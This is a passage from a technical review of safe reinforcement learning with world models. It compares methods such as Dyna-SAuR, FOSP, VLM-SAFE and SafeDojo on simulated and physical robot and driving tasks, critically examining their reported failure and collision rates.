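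Dyna-SAuR then trains the task policy with the filter in place, both in the model and in the real environment. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty about more states, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Eisele and colleagues checked the model's accuracy on a task where a cart has to carry a balanced pole to a distant goal. Every state and action they tested in the low-uncertainty region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well beyond this region, so the filter was more restrictive than necessary.

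Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, over ten runs each. On the cart task and a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the others. No run on the cart task had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR's reward was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walker. Its performance on the walker then stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the certain region expands too slowly when the state has many dimensions (17, compared with 4 for the cart).

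The failure counts exclude the initial data. Before counting began, Dyna-SAuR received a set of recordings, and the methods that could not learn from recordings took an equal number of real steps instead. The model also works with measured positions and velocities, not images. To use the method with an RSSM, a designer would need a reliable way to recognise failure from a latent state, which brings back the problem of training a cost head on examples of harm.

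### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | Needed before safe learning can begin | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA and CAP | Some recordings, even from random actions, but early violations are likely | A place where accidents do little damage |
| CERL | A starting policy within the limit | A simulator or an existing controller |
| ActSafe, camera version | Enough varied experience to train the model and policy | Supervised practice or a simulator |
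| SOOPER | A policy that can take over safely wherever the robot may go | A simulator, recordings or an existing controller |
| Dyna-SAuR | A rule for recognising failure, and recordings | An engineer's specification and existing logs |

SOOPER seems the most practical choice for a machine that already has a cautious controller, and it is the only one of these methods whose paper includes a hardware trial. Dyna-SAuR suits machines whose failures are easy to define from measurements, such as a pole falling past a certain angle. ActSafe requires the least of a camera-guided robot, but only because its practical version allows unsafe behaviour at first.

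Checking the prior knowledge also takes real interaction. If a policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without an accident, a designer can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that a fallback policy has an accident in fewer than 1% of episodes therefore takes about 300 accident-free episodes. These episodes would have to start from the kinds of states where the policy may need to take over.

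## Does the method work on robots, in driving and with other kinds of model?

Safe world models have prevented accidents in physical trials with robot arms, but in two of those trials the robot still hit or spilled something in about a quarter of runs. In driving, nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. The main exception is SOOPER, which used a small remote-controlled race car. Developers have also added cost predictions to several kinds of world model other than the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), some of them much larger.

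### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recordings. It doesn't explore, so it has no accidents while it trains, but someone still has to make the recordings, including those of accidents. The larger problem is that the recordings contain no evidence about actions that nobody took.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They trained an RSSM on recordings of random driving and used it to identify the states from which a crash was unavoidable. The result agreed with the exact answer for 97.6% of states. When they trained a model on recordings with only left turns and straight driving, it classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

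This error was on the cautious side, but *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a model can also hallucinate where it lacks data, which leads to failures. An agent that explores can correct such an error after an accident, but an agent trained offline collects no new data, so the error remains until deployment.

The usual precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, do this during an offline stage and then let the agent improve through real interaction. They use SafeDreamer's world model but change how the policy learns. In the offline stage it raises the probability of recorded actions, and each action has the weight

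$$w = (1-u)\,e^{\beta A^R} + u\,e^{-\beta A^C}.$$

Here $u$ is the estimated probability that the agent will violate the constraint after the current state, $A^R$ and $A^C$ are the reward and cost advantages, and $\beta$ is 10. Suppose a recorded shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.1 and a cost advantage of 0.2. Its weight is 2.46 in a state with $u = 0.1$ and 0.39 in a state with $u = 0.9$. The policy therefore learns mostly from high-reward actions in safe states and low-cost actions in dangerous ones.

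For the online stage, Cao and colleagues freeze this policy and train a second one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent picks one at random, favouring the one with more expected reward and less expected cost. This preference may be very weak. On the robot arm, where rewards and costs are 0 or 1, the printed formula, with its temperature of 10, would never give either policy a probability above 55%. Perhaps the 10 is an inverse temperature, which would make the preference much stronger.

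In simulation, on five camera tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, most of the safety came from the online stage. After offline training alone, the average episode cost was 7.6 for FOSP and 7.8 for SafeDreamer trained on the same recordings, but FOSP earned more reward (11.1 against 6.7). After 500,000 steps of interaction with the benchmark, the cost fell to 0.5 for FOSP and 1.0 for SafeDreamer. Those steps don't include the training needed to make the recordings, two thirds of which came from SafeDreamer and DreamerV3 agents that had each already trained for 1.5 million steps on the task.

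The mix of safe and unsafe recordings also mattered. On PointGoal2, training on mostly safe recordings produced an aggressive policy with frequent violations, while training on mostly unsafe ones produced a policy too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues give a reasonable explanation for this counterintuitive result. A model trained on an unbalanced set of recordings predicts costs badly, and the policy depends on those predictions.

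### FOSP on a physical arm

Cao and colleagues also ran FOSP on a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to touch a target inside a 25-centimetre square without touching the obstacles, using 64×64 images from a fixed camera and the position of its hand. A person steered the arm through 200 recorded runs, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. The experimenters labelled the rewards and costs by hand.

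After offline training, the arm was tested on three tasks that were not in the recordings: one with different obstacles, one with a different target and one with more obstacles. Fine-tuning on each task then lasted about 40 trials. The table totals the results of 20 tests per task at each stage.

| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
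| During fine-tuning | 24 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| After fine-tuning | 35 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Fine-tuning on a physical robot clearly helped and needed very little data. But the policy from offline training was not safe on new tasks, and neither was the fine-tuning process. At the collision rate in the middle row, 40 trials would include about 17 collisions. Cao and colleagues write that FOSP learned these tasks with zero violations, which may be true of the example runs they picture but does not match their totals. The collision rates are also uncertain because each task had only 20 tests. Two of the tasks had four collisions in 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%.

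### Safety scores from a vision-language model

FOSP needs somebody to label every recorded step with a cost. Many of the things that make a driving scene dangerous, such as a pedestrian standing near the kerb, are hard to express as a cost. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gets judgements of danger from a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images. All its experiments used the driving simulator CARLA.

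Their procedure has four steps:

1. Trained DreamerV3 agents drive around, and the system records them.
2. For each recorded moment, the vision-language model receives the front camera image and the car's speed. It returns a safety score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The prompt gives reference points: 1.0 for an empty motorway, 0.5 for a pedestrian near the kerb, 0.3 for a red light or a car less than 10 metres ahead, and at most 0.1 for an imminent crash.
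3. A DreamerV3 model trains on the recordings with two extra heads, one for an ordinary cost and one for the safety score. It can then predict the score along imagined rollouts, so the car never has to run the vision-language model.
4. The policy learns from the recorded actions under a cost penalty, with the weight

$$\tilde{w} = \big(\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,\alpha\big)\,e^{\beta A^R}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero. In a state with a low score, the policy learns less from reward, so the cost penalty has relatively more influence.

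On six kinds of driving task, Qu and colleagues compared VLM-SAFE with FOSP, plain DreamerV3 and two offline methods without a world model. VLM-SAFE had the highest average driving score on five tasks and the lowest average cost on three. Adding the safety scores reduced cost on all six tasks, by 6% to 54%, though on four of them the reduction was smaller than the spread between runs. When they tripled the number of other cars on a four-lane road, VLM-SAFE's driving score fell by 48% and FOSP's by 59%.

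However, none of these agents drove well. VLM-SAFE completed 21% of its routes on average, while conservative Q-learning, one of the methods without a world model, completed 31%. VLM-SAFE's cost also exceeded its limit of 10 on two of the six kinds of task, reaching 42 on the long navigation routes.

The safety scores are least reliable around collisions, when they matter most. They generally fell as the simulator's risk measure rose, but they could stay high when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The recorded drivers were skilled, so their few collisions were often unusual, such as being hit from behind. The front camera also cannot show a car approaching from behind.

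A wrong score changes how strongly the policy learns from reward in that state. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a nearly fatal state with a correct score of 0.1 would have a reward weight factor of 0.19. If the vision-language model gave it 0.8, the factor would be 0.82, and the policy would learn from reward there more than four times as strongly as intended. If a harmless state's score is too low, the policy improves slowly there. However, the factor is the same for every action in a state, so a wrong score cannot by itself make a dangerous action rank above a safe one. The policy also gets no extra reward for reaching states with high scores, so it has no incentive to seek out overrated ones.

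As a safeguard, Qu and colleagues cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's risk measure exceeds 0.9. They describe 0.4 as the "danger" level, but their prompt puts danger at 0.2, and a score of 0.4 would still give a factor of 0.46. Because the cap relies on the simulator's risk measure, recordings from a real car would need another way to identify when the score is wrong.

### Does the simulator have to be an RSSM?

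Other designs can also predict the next state, the reward and the cost, but they have different weaknesses.

TD-MPC2, from 2024, has no decoder. Its developers left it out because, as *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) explains, reconstructing observations is expensive and much of what they contain is irrelevant to control. According to *Dream-MPC* (2026), all its parts are plain feed-forward networks, with about 5 million parameters in total and a latent state of 512 numbers. It chooses actions by searching over short imagined sequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simplified form of its loss, to which a cost adds one term:

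$$\mathcal{L} = (\hat{r}_t - r_t)^2 + (\hat{Q}_t - y_t)^2 + \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1})\|^2 + \underbrace{(\hat{c}_t - c_t)^2}_{\text{added for safety}}.$$

The first term trains the reward prediction. The second trains the critic towards its target $y_t$, and the third makes the predicted latent state match the encoding of the next observation.

Adding the term is easy, but getting the latent state to record hazards may be harder. This design is meant to leave out details that do not affect reward, which can include obstacles. The latent state must then learn about those obstacles from the cost labels alone, and unsafe steps are rare. SafeDreamer's cost failed to fall on PointGoal1 without its reconstruction loss, which suggests that this is a real problem. TD-MPC2 also has no recurrent memory, so the latent state soon loses an obstacle that is out of the camera's view. SPOWL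 shares both weaknesses but has worked well with sensor readings, where they matter less.

A transformer predicts directly from several past observations. Nakamura and colleagues used one in a physical trial in which a Franka robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles. Their transformer used the last three observations, and its latent state had 98,304 numbers, compared with 544 for the RSSM in their simulations. They trained it on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed a demonstrator spilling the sweets. Afterwards, they trained a small classifier to recognise a spill from the latent state. A designer can therefore add a safety signal to a trained world model without retraining it.

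They used this model to build a safety filter that takes over when the proposed action would lead to a state from which a spill is hard to avoid. A policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled some sweets in 11 of 15 physical runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills lost less than 5% of the bag's contents, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%. A policy that already lifted the bag properly spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter was not blocking every action.

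Nakamura and colleagues also built the filter on an RSSM, in a simulation where an arm had to lift a block from between two others. With the filter, a neighbouring block fell in 20% of runs, down from 36%. They compared this with a second filter based on the expected risk of a violation, which is closer to a constrained Markov decision process. When the second filter had a loose threshold, blocks fell in 28% of runs. A strict threshold reduced this only to 22%, and the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

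RSSMs can also run on physical robot arms. Cao and Bansal's tomato trials used one that was trained on 500 recordings, including 150 failures. Nobody has compared an RSSM and a transformer on the same physical safety task, so the choice between them depends on practical considerations.

Video models are the largest of these designs. They generate future images from past images and planned actions, and they start with general knowledge learned from large collections of video. Like Dreamer 4, they produce each prediction by removing noise from it in steps, but extra steps may add delay with little benefit. In tests of a safety check for robot arms, *WAtcher* (2026) found that using ten steps quadrupled the delay but barely changed the accuracy of the predicted video or the detection of failures.

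| Design | Memory | Speed | Prediction length in safety work | Adding a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | Recurrent, updated at every step | Fast, with thousands of rollouts on one processor | About 15 steps, then a critic | One more head, trained with the model |
| Decoder-free (TD-MPC2, SPOWL) | None, or the last few images | Fast, with a small network | About 3 steps in SPOWL, then critics | One more loss term, but hazards may be missing from the latent state |
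| Transformer (the Skittles trial) | The last 3 observations | Fast enough for 15 decisions a second | 1 step while acting, then a learned safety value | A classifier, added after training |
| Video model (*SafeDojo*) | A few recent images | Slow, with many large processors | Hundreds of steps, in blocks of 8 | A small head on the latent state |

### How far ahead the predictions hold

A long rollout is useful only if its later states are still accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this accuracy on three simulated control tasks for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a decoder-free model that learns without rewards. They gave each model a series of recorded actions and compared the latent states it predicted with those it inferred from the real observations. The tasks had no randomness, so a perfect model would score 100%.

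On a task where a cart swings up a pole, all three models scored at least 95% after 10 steps when they received exact positions and velocities. With camera images, DreamerV3 scored 64%, TD-MPC2 30% and LeWM 97%. Velocities were usually harder to recover from the latent states than positions, which is a worrying weakness for avoiding moving objects.

An agent could earn high reward without predicting accurately. TD-MPC2 solved the task from images despite its low prediction score, while LeWM earned a reward of only 151 from images, compared with 757 from exact measurements. TD-MPC2 probably succeeded because a good policy and critic can make up for a poor model. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its policy and critic and planned with its latent predictions alone, reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks with camera images.

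These tests had no costs, but they are directly relevant to safety because a cost head uses only the latent prediction to estimate the cost of an imagined state. High reward is therefore not a reason to trust predicted costs. No model was clearly best. DreamerV3's RSSM predicted better from images than TD-MPC2 but worse than LeWM, which predicted well but could not yet solve the task using its predictions.

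### Training a robot policy inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) applies the whole method to a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policy has 7 billion parameters, the video model has 14 billion, and the head that predicts contact with obstacles has 1 million.

For each update, the policy attempts one instruction 16 times inside the video model. A classifier estimates from the predicted images whether the task has succeeded. The safety head estimates the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. The method rescales reward and cost separately across the 16 attempts, subtracts cost times a Lagrange multiplier from reward, and makes the attempts with higher results more likely. It needs no critic because it compares each attempt with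 the others.

The cost limit of 0.2 allows an attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other risk, which has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19. The multiplier also changes slowly for training that lasts only 20 to 100 updates. If the average cost were 0.3, the multiplier would rise by 0.005 per update, or by 0.1 over 20 updates. Its starting value therefore strongly affects the results. On one simulated task, 38% of attempts succeeded without contact when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

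The simulated tests covered 16 tasks at two levels. At the first level, with obstacles close to the target object, *SafeDojo* completed 53.3% of attempts without contact. SafeVLA, a model-free method with a cost limit, completed 45.0%. At the second level, with obstacles in positions absent from training, *SafeDojo* completed 49.6% and SafeVLA 49.5%, a difference of about one attempt in 800.

The gain at the first level came mostly from finishing more tasks. Averaged over the tasks, *SafeDojo* avoided all contact in 73% of attempts and SafeVLA in 71%. At the second level, SafeVLA was slightly ahead, 76% to 74%. The world model reduced the harm in training. *SafeDojo* used 750 recorded collisions for each group of four tasks, while SafeVLA had 4,282 unsafe attempts in training on one such group. All of these collisions happened in simulation.

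The physical trials used Franka arms on five tasks, with a box in the way and ten attempts per task. Before the trials, the developers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task from the real robots. The table compares four methods that started from the same policy.

| Method | World model | Cost limit | Completed | Completed without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | 18 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
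| SafeVLA | No | Yes | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| WoVR | Yes | No | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| *SafeDojo* | Yes | Yes | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The two world-model methods completed far more tasks, and the two with a cost limit rarely touched the box when they succeeded. *SafeDojo* trained a separate policy for each task, which could have given it an advantage over WoVR. But WMPO, another world-model method without a cost limit, also trained a separate policy for each task and completed only 9 of 50 attempts without contact. Although each task had only ten attempts, these results are the best evidence from physical robots so far that predicting cost inside a world model makes a robot safer.

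Training the policy took 32 data-centre graphics processors, whereas LAMBDA trained its RSSM and policy on one. The safety labels also don't reflect how hard a contact was, and neither does Safety Gym's default cost.
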